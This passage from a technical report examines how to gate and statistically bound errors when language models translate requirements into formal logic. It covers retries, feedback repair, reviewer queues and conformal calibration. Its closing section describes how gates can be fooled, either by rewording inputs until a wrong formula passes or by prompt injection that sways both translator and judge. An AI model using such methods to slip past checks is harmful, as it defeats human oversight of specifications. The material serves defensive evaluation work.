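| 20 | 0.004% | 58% |

For a 95% chance that all 20 accepted formulas are right, each would need a 99.7% chance of being right, which is higher than the accuracy of VeriTrans's highest-scoring group. The independence assumption probably makes the table too pessimistic. Requirements from one document share terms and a writing style, so a model may translate all of one document well and make many mistakes in another.

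Errors also compound in datasets written by people. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked 275 items from FOLIO's validation set by hand and found wrong first-order formulas in 42.5% of them. Of the 275 items, 73 are stories averaging about six sentences, and a story counts as right only if every sentence is. The 42.5% rate therefore need not conflict with tests in which models matched the reference for about 80% of single FOLIO sentences.

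### Requiring every formula to pass

Clark and Katz compared three policies in their first-order reasoning test. Under the strict policy, a program could answer only after FOL-Proof had certified the question and every premise. The mixed policy used a certified formula when one of three small models had produced one, and an unchecked formula otherwise. The unchecked policy used the first formula that the reasoning program could process. Each cell shows the percentage of questions answered, followed by the percentage of those answers that were right.

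| Policy | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified formulas only | 25.5 / 100 | 70.2 / 100 | 56.7 / 100 |
| Mixed | 89.8 / 88.0 | 96.6 / 96.1 | 87.4 / 100 |
| Unchecked | 89.8 / 85.2 | 96.5 / 88.4 | 51.9 / 98.6 |

On ProofWriter, which has 20,058 questions, the mixed policy gave about 10,700 more right answers and about 2,200 more wrong answers than the strict one. The strict policy is therefore better there only if a wrong answer is more than about five times as bad as a missing right one. That is easily true for a safety specification, but perhaps not for a tool that suggests answers for a person to check.

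On PrOntoQA, the mixed policy answered far more questions than the strict one and still made no mistakes. The program answered these questions only if it could derive the statement or its negation, so a bad formula could leave a question unanswered instead of producing a wrong answer.

### Leaving out the rejected requirements

If a team keeps only the accepted formulas, the specification will usually be weaker than the document, because removing a formula can only permit more cases. The plant's two rules, (T∧C)→(S∨A) and S→A, together permit 11 of 16 cases. If the gate rejects S→A, the remaining rule permits 15 cases, including shutdowns without an alarm. If it rejects the emergency rule instead, S→A alone permits 12 cases, including one in which an overheating plant with its cooling offline neither shuts down nor sounds an alarm.

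Some results from a partial specification are reliable if the accepted formulas are faithful. If the accepted formulas entail a claim, the complete specification does too. A design that violates an accepted formula also violates the complete specification, and any contradiction among the accepted formulas remains when the missing ones are added. Other results may change with those additions, such as a finding that a design passes, that the formulas are consistent, or that a claim doesn't follow from them.

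A tool can therefore report violations at once, but it should attach a list of the missing requirements to every passing result. A monitor that controls an AI agent could also refer an action to a person if the action involves an atom from a missing requirement.

The missing requirements may also be the ones that most need checking. Nested conditions and exceptions were common among the Texas rules that failed the round-trip check whichever repair method was used. Brunello and colleagues similarly warn that keeping only the formulas a model approves may discard the hardest examples.

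### Trying again

The easiest response to a rejection is to ask the model for another formula. At temperature zero, it will usually return the same formula, so a retry needs random sampling, a different prompt or a different model. But each retry is another chance for a wrong formula to be accepted.

By its reported figures, VeriTrans's gate accepts about 10% of wrong formulas at a threshold of 80. Suppose the model always misreads a particular requirement, but writes it differently each time, so that each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of three wrong attempts passes is

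1 − 0.9³ = 27%.

Suppose a document has 100 requirements, and the model always translates the same 80 correctly and the other 20 incorrectly. The gate accepts each correct attempt with probability 70% and each incorrect attempt with probability 10%.

| Attempts allowed | Right formulas accepted | Wrong formulas accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| 3 | 78 | 5 | 93% |
| Unlimited | 80 | 20 | 80% |

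Allowing three attempts recovers most of the false rejects but more than doubles the false accepts. With unlimited attempts, every requirement eventually passes, and precision is the same as with no gate.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for a single task. Let k be the probability that the gate accepts an attempt, and let "precision" be the probability that an accepted attempt is right. If attempts are independent, the chance of ending up with a right answer after at most n attempts is

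precision × (1 − (1−k)ⁿ).

More attempts bring this chance closer to the precision but never above it. Retrying doesn't change the precision for a single requirement, but it lowers the precision over a whole document because the easy requirements pass early and most retries go to the hard ones.

Difficulty varies widely in practice. In one of Iyengar's examples, a small Llama model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A model would probably also fail repeatedly on requirements that confuse it, though Iyengar did not test translation into logic.

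A second judge may not catch what the first one missed. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Iyengar also proves that, with many attempts, a majority vote over several judgments lowers the achievable precision if it increases false accepts by a larger factor than correct accepts. Suppose a judge accepts each right formula 90% of the time, accepts each of a fifth of the wrong formulas 80% of the time, and always rejects the other wrong formulas. Taking the majority of three independent judgments raises the acceptance rate for right formulas to 97%, a factor of 1.08. The rate for wrong formulas rises from 16% to 18%, a factor of 1.12, so precision falls slightly. Real judges met Iyengar's condition for lower precision on one of the two benchmarks examined.

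*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) contrasts such judges with proof checkers, which never accept a wrong proof and so allow unlimited retries. A gate for translations has no such guarantee, so it needs a limit on attempts. The chance of a false accept over n attempts is at most n times the chance on a single attempt. To keep the total at 10% over three independent attempts, the gate could accept at most about 3.5% of wrong formulas on each attempt.

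Another option is to generate several formulas at once and keep the one with the highest score. Iyengar shows that as the number of formulas grows, the precision of this method approaches that of the highest-scoring formulas. The method would work badly with VeriTrans's word-based score, because a reversed implication can score 100.

Amrollahi and colleagues' round-trip check gives some evidence that retries let through worse translations. With Claude as the translator, 67 of their 150 traffic rules passed before any repair, and a separate entailment model flagged 5 of these (7%) as unrelated to the original text or contradicting it. Starting again from the original text got 30 more rules through, of which the entailment model flagged 7 (23%). Repairing the diagnosed step instead got 61 more through, of which it flagged 7 (11%). Under both methods, the newly accepted rules were flagged at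 a higher rate than those that passed before repair, but the numbers are small and the entailment model is unreliable.

### Repairing with feedback

A rejection is more useful to a model if it includes the reason. Clark and Katz gave a model up to three attempts to fix each of 500 first-order formulas that FOL-Proof had rejected because they matched no reading of the sentence.

| What the model received | Formulas certified |
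|---|---|
| Only the news that its formula had failed | 4.8% |
| A short diagnosis | 22.8% |
| The diagnosis and structural differences from nearby readings | 22.2% |
| All of this plus the formulas for those readings | 62.6% |
| All of this plus cases where the formulas differ | 61.6% |

The large jump came from showing the model acceptable answers. These answers came from the grammar rather than the benchmark, so a real project could do the same. But the model then does little more than copy a formula, and a program could insert one of the readings directly. If the sentence had several readings, someone would still have to choose between them. FOL-Proof shows the readings closest to the model's rejected formula, which may not include the one the sentence's author meant.

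FOL-Proof ends the repair loop when it can't analyse a sentence. This is sensible, because the failure comes from a limitation of the grammar and isn't evidence that the model's formula is wrong.

Amazon uses feedback from a checker to revise a chatbot's answers. An and colleagues tested this on the policies of six businesses, after people had corrected the formal rules. A language model rewrote each answer the checker didn't approve, and the share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds.

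How often the language model fixed an answer depended on why the checker had withheld approval. Within five rounds, it fixed 83% of the answers that contradicted the policy and 69% of those that could be either true or false. It fixed only 25% of the answers whose translations disagreed, and none of those whose premises the policy ruled out. For the ambiguous answers, An and colleagues found it more effective to revise the policy's formal model.

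Revision also gives a weak gate more chances to approve an answer it should reject. An and colleagues' other test set included 14 questions that human annotators had judged unanswerable from the source document. After up to ten rounds of revision, three gates based on language-model judges had each approved answers to all 14. A gate that combined three judgments had approved answers to 9, and Amazon's checker had approved an answer to 1.

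A chatbot may change its answer to anything the policy supports, but a translator must keep to the meaning of the original text. A model that repairs a rejected formula could get it accepted by dropping the difficult part of the requirement. The new formula should therefore be compared with the original text in each round, and the log should keep the rejected versions so that a reviewer can see what changed.

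### Asking the author or a reviewer

If the text has two admissible readings, translating it again can only pick one of them. The text's author can identify the intended reading by judging a single case on which the formulas differ. Asking the author is appropriate when translations disagree because the text is unclear, but wasteful when the model has just misplaced a negation.

Other rejections need a reviewer who can read both the requirement and the formula. Brunello and colleagues used a language model to set the order of review. The model marked each formula as right, wrong or uncertain and proposed a replacement where it flagged a problem. Malformed outputs came first in the queue, followed by formulas marked uncertain, then wrong, then right.

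They then simulated a reviewer who fixes every error. With Gemma 4, an open model from Google, 90% of the FOLIO formulas were right after the reviewer had checked about 20%. Reaching 90% by reviewing the original dataset in random order would have required checking 76%. For MALLS, the figures were about 5% and 76%. Part of the gain came from the model's replacements, which had fixed some formulas before the reviewer saw them.

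The model marked about half of the formulas in each dataset as correct, and more than 97% of those were correct. At a cost ratio of 20 to 1, a team could accept this group without review. The method depends on the model rarely marking correct formulas as wrong, so Brunello and colleagues recommend checking this on a small sample first.

The two reviewers who corrected these datasets initially disagreed about whether the formula was correct in 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items. At least one of them was wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate was at least about 4%.

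This limits how strict a gate should be. Suppose reviewers make the wrong decision on 5% of the formulas they receive. With VeriTrans's reported figures and a threshold of 80, the gate accepts 34 wrong formulas and the reviewers leave about 41 errors among the 829 rejected ones, for a total of 75. Raising the threshold to 90 cuts the gate's errors to 14, but the reviewers now handle 1,300 formulas and leave 65 errors, for a total of 79. The total rises because formulas scoring between 80 and 90 are wrong only 4.4% of the time, less often than the reviewers are. Instead of raising the threshold, the team would do better to have two people check each rejected formula and discuss any disagreement, as Brunello and colleagues did.

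## Putting a bound on the errors that remain

Any practical gate lets some wrong formulas through. A team can check a sample to estimate how many, then calculate a statistical upper limit from that estimate. The limit is useful only if it applies to the error rate the team cares about.

### Three error rates

Suppose a team translates 1,000 requirements and its gate accepts 400 of the formulas, 20 of which are wrong. The error rate among accepted formulas is 5%. The rate of accepted errors among all requirements is 2%, because the 600 rejected formulas count as harmless. If the gate had accepted just 40 formulas, including the same 20 wrong ones, the rate among all requirements would still be 2%, but half of the formulas in the specification would be wrong.

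The share of specifications that contain an error is a separate quantity, which depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the 400 accepted formulas belong to 20 specifications of 20 formulas each. If all the errors are in one specification, 5% of the specifications are faulty, but if each specification has one error, they are all faulty. If each formula independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 64% of the specifications are faulty, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

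Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call the rate among all inputs the marginal deployment risk and the average rate among accepted items the selective deployment risk. They recommend the marginal risk for a user with a fixed limit on total harm, and the selective risk for a user who wants to accept only low-risk items. A specification usually needs the selective risk, because a solver works only with the accepted formulas.

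### What VeriTrans's bound covers

Liu and Srivastva use a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent scores lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average differs from its expected value by at least t is at most

2 × exp(−2nt²).

With n = 2,100 and t = 0.05, the bound is 2 × exp(−10.5), or about 0.000055. The scores are VeriTrans's round-trip similarities, which averaged 80.2%. If the SATBench puzzles are a random sample of a larger set, the average similarity over that set is very likely to be between 75% and 85%.

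Liu and Srivastva cite this bound to support their claim that hallucination is low, but it is unrelated to how many formulas are wrong. A translator that reversed every implication could score 100 on every puzzle, and the bound would be just as small.

The same inequality would be informative if each score recorded whether a formula was right or wrong. In VeriTrans's reported results, about 34 (2.7%) of the 1,271 formulas that scored at least 80 did not match the reference. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.4 percentage points, for an upper limit of 6.1%, though an exact calculation gives a tighter limit.

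### Checking a random sample

The most direct way to bound the error rate is to have people check a random sample of accepted formulas. If the sample has n formulas and k of them are wrong, the exact 95% upper limit is the error rate U at which finding k or fewer errors would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ C(n,i) × Uⁱ × (1−U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k.

C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i formulas from n. When k is 0, the equation reduces to (1−U)ⁿ = 0.05. A sample of 299 formulas with no errors gives U = 1%. Each error found makes the same limit more expensive:

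| Errors found | Sample needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

For 34 errors in 1,271 formulas, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3.6%. That limit would apply to VeriTrans only if its "CNF equivalence", which it doesn't define, measured whether formulas were correct. It probably doesn't, given the mismatch with VeriTrans's label accuracy described earlier.

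Acar and Goldweber found that their selection method was safe on all 20 of the cloud rules where the candidates disagreed. With so few rules, the exact upper limit on the true failure rate would be 14%, even if the rules were a random sample.

Their proof of safety assumes both that the language model's judgments are sound and that the strongest candidates guarantee the requirement. In the larger test, a model flagged 10 selections for which no candidate guaranteed the requirement, in addition to the three that came from wrong judgments. A proof like this holds only when its assumptions do, so the team still has to measure how often they fail.

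### Bounding a whole specification

Suppose a team wants at most a 5% chance that a specification of 20 formulas contains an error. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the 20 individual chances, whether or not the errors are independent, so an error rate of 0.25% per formula is low enough. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the team would have to check 1,197 accepted formulas and find no errors.

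The team could also check whole specifications. If 59 randomly chosen specifications contain no errors, then at most 5% of all such specifications are faulty, at 95% confidence. With 20 formulas per specification, this means checking 1,180 formulas, which is about the same amount of work. The bound remains valid when errors cluster within a document, as when a model misunderstands one term and mistranslates every rule that uses it. The usual calculation for single formulas treats each formula as independent evidence, so its bound is too low if many of the formulas come from the same few documents.

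### Choosing the threshold on the same data

The binomial limit assumes that the team fixed its threshold before looking at the sample. If the team instead tries ten thresholds, each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 50%. Keeping the threshold with the lowest limit makes the team more likely to choose one whose limit is too low.

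The simplest solution is for the team to choose the threshold on one sample and compute the limit on another. If labels are scarce, the team can use one sample for both but compute each of the ten limits at 99.5% confidence. An error-free sample must then contain 528 accepted formulas, instead of 299, to give a 1% limit. Alternatively, the team can commit to testing the thresholds from strictest to loosest and stopping at the first one whose limit is above the target. Each test can then use 95% confidence, because a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target can be accepted only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes by chance.

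*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) develops a more general correction for thresholds that a developer picks from a grid after seeing the data. It also explains that the error rate among accepted items is harder to bound than the rate among all inputs because the number of accepted items, like the number of errors, varies from sample to sample.

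The sample has to come from the same process that produces the specification. If the real system retries after a rejection, a sample of first attempts will understate its error rate, because retries let through more of the wrong formulas. A new model or prompt can also change the error rate, so the team needs a new sample after either change.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction uses a system's uncertain scores to build a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It needs calibration examples with known answers and a score for how badly an answer seems to fit its question.

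Suppose a team has 19 requirements whose correct formulas are known, and has scored how badly each formula seems to fit its requirement. It then takes a twentieth requirement from the same source. If the 20 requirements are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order, the score of the twentieth requirement's correct formula is equally likely to hold any rank, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the worst. If the team keeps every candidate formula that scores no worse than the worst of the 19, this "prediction set" will contain the correct formula at least 95% of the time.

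With n calibration examples and an acceptable failure rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position

⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉,

counting from the best score and rounding up. For 200 examples and a 1% failure rate, this is the 199th score. A 1% failure rate needs at least 99 examples.

Even a poor model's prediction sets will contain the right answer as often as guaranteed, but they will be large. This guarantee is an average over many calibration samples and many new requirements, so one unlucky calibration sample can give a cut-off that fails more often.

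### ConformalNL2LTL

A solver needs one formula, so it can't use a prediction set that contains two. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having the system ask for help. The system translates instructions for robots into temporal logic, writing the formula one operator or atom at a time.

At each step, the system queries GPT-4o ten times for the next symbol and uses the frequency of each answer as a measure of confidence. The same procedure would work for propositional formulas. After (T∧C), for example, the model might return → eight times and ∧ twice. With a cut-off of 30%, only → remains and the system continues. With a cut-off of 15%, both symbols remain, so the system queries DeepSeek-V3 in the same way and keeps only the symbols in both models' sets. If more than one is left, a user chooses. If none is right, the user stops the translation, which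 counts as a failure.

The calibration covers the whole formula. For each calibration task, the system finds the lowest frequency that either model gave to the correct symbol at any step. A cut-off based on these lowest frequencies ensures, with the chosen probability, that the set contains the correct symbol at every step of a new formula. Sundarsingh and colleagues prove that the finished formula then matches the instruction with at least that probability, provided the user always picks the correct symbol when it is among the options. The number of queries and the rule for merging synonyms must also stay the same between calibration and use.

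In each of ten trials, the researchers used 200 tasks for calibration and 20 for testing. They also repeated the experiment without the second model.

| Target | Correct, two models | Formulas needing a user | Correct, one model | Formulas needing a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

The results are close to the targets, but 200 test translations are too few to confirm the strictest one. If two of the 200 were wrong, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

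The assumption about the user matters most when the system asks for help often. Suppose a user makes a wrong choice in 5% of the formulas that need help. At a 99% target, this adds about 0.2 percentage points of error with two models. With one model, it adds about 1.8 points, which is more than the 1% error that the target allows. If the set contains only one symbol and that symbol is wrong, the user can't catch the error because the system never asks.

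The tasks were simple commands, such as picking up a bottle in one room while staying out of another, and 81% needed four atoms or fewer. Most of the models' mistakes were misplaced parentheses, which can occur in propositional formulas too.

### SCP-NL2TL

In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use calibration to decide whether to accept a finished formula. Their method works with any translator because it needs only the instruction and the output. It averages two signals into a score, and a higher score means more reason for suspicion. For the first signal, GPT-5.2 translates the formula back into English, and GPT-5.4 rates how well the result matches the original instruction on logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. The second signal is the disagreement among five translations of the same instruction, measured as the share that fall outside the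 largest group of equivalent formulas.

The researchers tested the method on two temporal logics and on a logic that also describes spatial relations. When GPT-5.2 translated into Signal Temporal Logic (STL), one of the two temporal logics, 48% of its formulas were wrong. A randomly chosen wrong formula got a worse combined score than a randomly chosen right one 71% of the time. The figure was 66% for disagreement alone and 63% for back-translation alone, so the two signals seem to detect somewhat different errors. When all five translations agreed, 37.5% of the formulas were still wrong.

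To set the threshold, the method takes n calibration examples with known answers and chooses the loosest threshold for which

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 200 examples and α = 10%, the threshold can accept at most 19 errors. The proof adds one new example to the 200 and holds out each of the 201 in turn. At most 20 of the 201 could be errors that a threshold set on the other 200 would accept. The new example is equally likely to be any of the 201, so the chance that it is an accepted error is at most 20/201, just under 10%.

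The guarantee bounds wrong accepted formulas as a share of all inputs, not as a share of accepted formulas. With a combined calibration set of 600 STL examples, the gate accepted 34.7% of the formulas at α = 10%, so up to 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong. That is better than 48%, but few engineers would trust a specification that could contain so many errors.

A useless score can also meet the guarantee. A gate that accepted about 21% of formulas at random would keep accepted errors near 10% of all inputs, but 48% of the formulas it accepted would be wrong. With a perfect score, it could accept about 62% of formulas, made up of all the correct ones and the permitted number of wrong ones. Dividing α by the acceptance rate gives the largest share of accepted formulas that can be wrong under this kind of guarantee.

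### The lowest error level the method can certify

The method can't certify every value of α. Formulas with the same score have to be accepted or rejected together, so the smallest possible group of accepted formulas is the one tied for the best score. If L₀ of the calibration formulas in that group are wrong, the lowest level that the method can certify is

(L₀ + 1) / (n + 1).

With 200 examples and no errors in the best group, the lowest level is 0.5%. But disagreement among five translations can take only a few values, so formulas often tie. In the combined STL set, the lowest level for disagreement alone was 27%, which corresponds to 161 wrong formulas whose five translations all agreed. Averaging in the finer-grained back-translation score reduced the lowest level to 4.8%.

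If a user sets α below the lowest level, the method rejects everything. This happened with Linear Temporal Logic at α = 10% when the researchers combined all the calibration examples for that logic, because the translator was wrong on at least half of the formulas. A team can work out the lowest level before deploying the system, and so know whether it needs more examples, a finer score or a better translator.

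### Why ordinary conformal calibration fails here

Wang and colleagues compared their threshold with one set by the ordinary conformal rule, using the same scores and data. The table shows the percentage of all STL inputs that led to an accepted error when α was 10%, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

| Atoms in the formula | No gate | Wang and colleagues' rule | Ordinary conformal rule |
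|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 42.3 | 6.9 | 32.6 |
| 3 | 43.4 | 9.7 | 32.9 |
| 4 or more | 55.1 | 9.4 | 37.3 |

The ordinary rule is designed to accept right answers and doesn't limit how many wrong ones are accepted with them. A stricter target can even increase the number of accepted errors. For the longest formulas, lowering α from 10% to 5% raised accepted errors from 37.3% to 48.5% of inputs, because keeping more of the right answers required a looser threshold. A team should therefore check which event a conformal guarantee bounds, since two gates with the same α can have very different guarantees.

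### Bounding the share of accepted formulas that are wrong

Other conformal methods aim at the rate that matters more for a specification. Bai and Jin's method controls the average share of harm per accepted item in a batch. When each formula is simply right or wrong, it reduces to an earlier method that is easy to state. Suppose a team has n labelled formulas and a batch of m new ones. At a given threshold, W of the labelled formulas are wrong but pass, and A of the new formulas pass. The estimated share of accepted formulas that are wrong is

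m × (W + 1) / ((n + 1) × A).

The team uses the loosest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below α. For example, with 600 labelled formulas and 300 new ones, a threshold that accepts 6 wrong labelled formulas and 150 of the new formulas gives an estimate of 2.3%. With the chosen threshold, the share of accepted formulas that are wrong is at most α on average over many batches, counting a batch with no accepted formulas as having no errors.

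*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) first uses one threshold to decide which inputs to accept, then another to decide how many candidate answers to keep for each. This method would suit a team that wants a short list of formulas for a person to choose from.

These conformal guarantees hold on average, whereas the binomial limit gives 95% confidence about one particular gate. A team that calibrates once and keeps its threshold for a year would do well to use both, setting the threshold by a conformal rule and then checking a fresh sample of what the gate accepts.

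### When new inputs differ from the calibration data

All of these bounds assume that future requirements resemble the ones the team checked. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, lists distribution shift (a change in the kind of input) as the characteristic way that conformal guarantees fail.

Sundarsingh and colleagues measured such a failure by calibrating their system on delivery tasks and testing it on communication, human–robot interaction and exploration tasks. With targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, it translated only 79.5%, 80.5% and 84.5% of the new tasks correctly. At the strictest target, the error rate was about 15 times the 1% allowed. Users had to help with 6% of the formulas, up from 4%, so they had little warning that the system was failing.

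Wang and colleagues add a filter meant to detect unfamiliar instructions before translation. It represents each instruction as a list of numbers and measures its distance to the most similar instructions in a reference set. The filter rejects an instruction if this distance is greater than it was for nearly all of the calibration instructions. On average, it rejects at most 5% of familiar instructions.

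They tested the filter by calibrating on formulas of one length and translating formulas of another, with α set to 10%. According to their table, accepted errors exceeded 10% of inputs in four of the six combinations without the filter and in one of the six with it, though their text gives slightly different counts. In that one, the system had calibrated on formulas with four or more atoms and then translated ones with three. The filter rejected only 2.6% of these instructions, and accepted errors stayed at 15.1%.

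The same table shows accepted errors of 12.5% and 13.7% for two lengths even without a shift. A guarantee that holds on average over many calibration samples evidently doesn't protect a team that draws a bad sample.

When only the mix of inputs changes, a team can sometimes correct for it. Suppose a new project has twice as many long requirements, but the gate is as reliable on long ones as before. Giving the long calibration examples more weight restores the guarantee, and Bai and Jin extend their method to this case. Reweighting doesn't help if the new requirements contain constructions that the calibration set lacked. For example, SATBench puzzles can't be reweighted to represent a safety manual full of exceptions.

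A team can also calibrate separately for each type of requirement, so that easy ones don't hide errors in hard ones. It has to define the types carefully, because length is not a reliable guide to difficulty. In STL, GPT-5.2 made the most errors on the longest formulas, but in Linear Temporal Logic it made the most on the shortest.

### Paraphrases

A shift can be hard to see even when the subject stays the same. In *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested how rewording affects translation, mostly into first-order logic. They rewrote existing reasoning problems with synonyms, paraphrases and changed sentence structure. Human and model judges rated the rewritten problems at least 4.2 out of 5 for keeping the same meaning and logic, but GPT-4's average accuracy over six tests still fell from 88% to 57%.

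The main cause was inconsistent vocabulary. A model might use one symbol for "student" and another for "the pupil", which breaks the link between two premises, just as a second alarm atom does in the plant's rules. Telling the model to use consistent symbols and giving it examples made no significant difference. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 81% when it had to keep a table of which expressions share a symbol.

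A propositional translator with a fixed list of atoms should be less affected, because it can't create a new symbol for each synonym, but it could still choose the wrong atom. A filter like Wang and colleagues' would probably not detect the rewording, since Li and colleagues kept only rewrites that a similarity model placed close to the original sentences.

Wording also affects translation into richer formal languages. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) reports that paraphrases affected whether GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced valid and faithful formal mathematics. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026), one style of paraphrase raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's score from 1.2% to 12.7% but lowered ProofBridge's from 21.3% to 17.6%. An error bound measured on one author's style may therefore be too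 low or too high for another's.

### When the labels are wrong

A bound on disagreement with the reference formulas bounds errors only if those formulas are correct. Wang and colleagues found 114 instructions that their benchmark pairs with conflicting formulas, so no gate could satisfy all of its labels. Sundarsingh and colleagues note that their guarantee holds only for the labeller's reading of ambiguous instructions. If a user reads "while" differently from the labeller, that difference is itself a distribution shift.

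Reviewers' mistakes affect the binomial limit in a predictable way. If reviewers notice only 80% of wrong formulas and find none in a sample of 299, the limit is 1% for errors they would notice and 1%/0.8, or 1.25%, for all errors. If the formulas are all right but reviewers mistakenly reject 2% of them, they will report about six errors in 299, which gives a limit of nearly 4%. Having a second person examine each reported error takes little work and removes most of this inflation. Missed errors are harder to find, but the team can estimate the share missed by planting some known wrong formulas in the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch.

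### When someone writes text to pass the gate

Statistical guarantees assume that nobody chooses inputs in response to the gate. An author who wants to add or omit a particular rule can reword a sentence until the gate accepts the formula they want. This has the same effect as unlimited retries. If a gate accepts 10% of wrong formulas, ten independent wordings give a 65% chance that at least one wrong formula gets through. The limit on attempts must therefore cover the author's rewordings as well as the model's retries.

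A source document can also contain instructions addressed to the language model, which is called prompt injection. These instructions can affect the translator and any judge that reads the same document, so their agreement would no longer be good evidence that the formula is right. AWS warns that Amazon's policy checker offers no protection against prompt injection and validates manipulated content exactly as it receives it. Both Liu and Srivastva, and Wang and colleagues, tested their gates only on benchmark text, so their error rates don't measure resistance to such attacks.

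Some checks are harder to manipulate this way. A solver and a hand-written grammar don't follow instructions in the text, and a fixed template describes an altered formula literally. A model that back-translates the formula without seeing the document is also less exposed, although the model that compares the two texts still reads the original. Teams that accept documents from outsiders should also have a person look for passages addressed to the software.

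Continuing to check random samples after deployment can reveal a gradual shift. If a team checks 59 accepted formulas each month and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the month's error rate is below 5%. But random checks are unlikely to catch a single planted rule, since in a month with 1,000 accepted formulas, a sample of 59 has a 5.9% chance of including it. For rules where one wrong formula could cause serious harm, a person has to check every formula.
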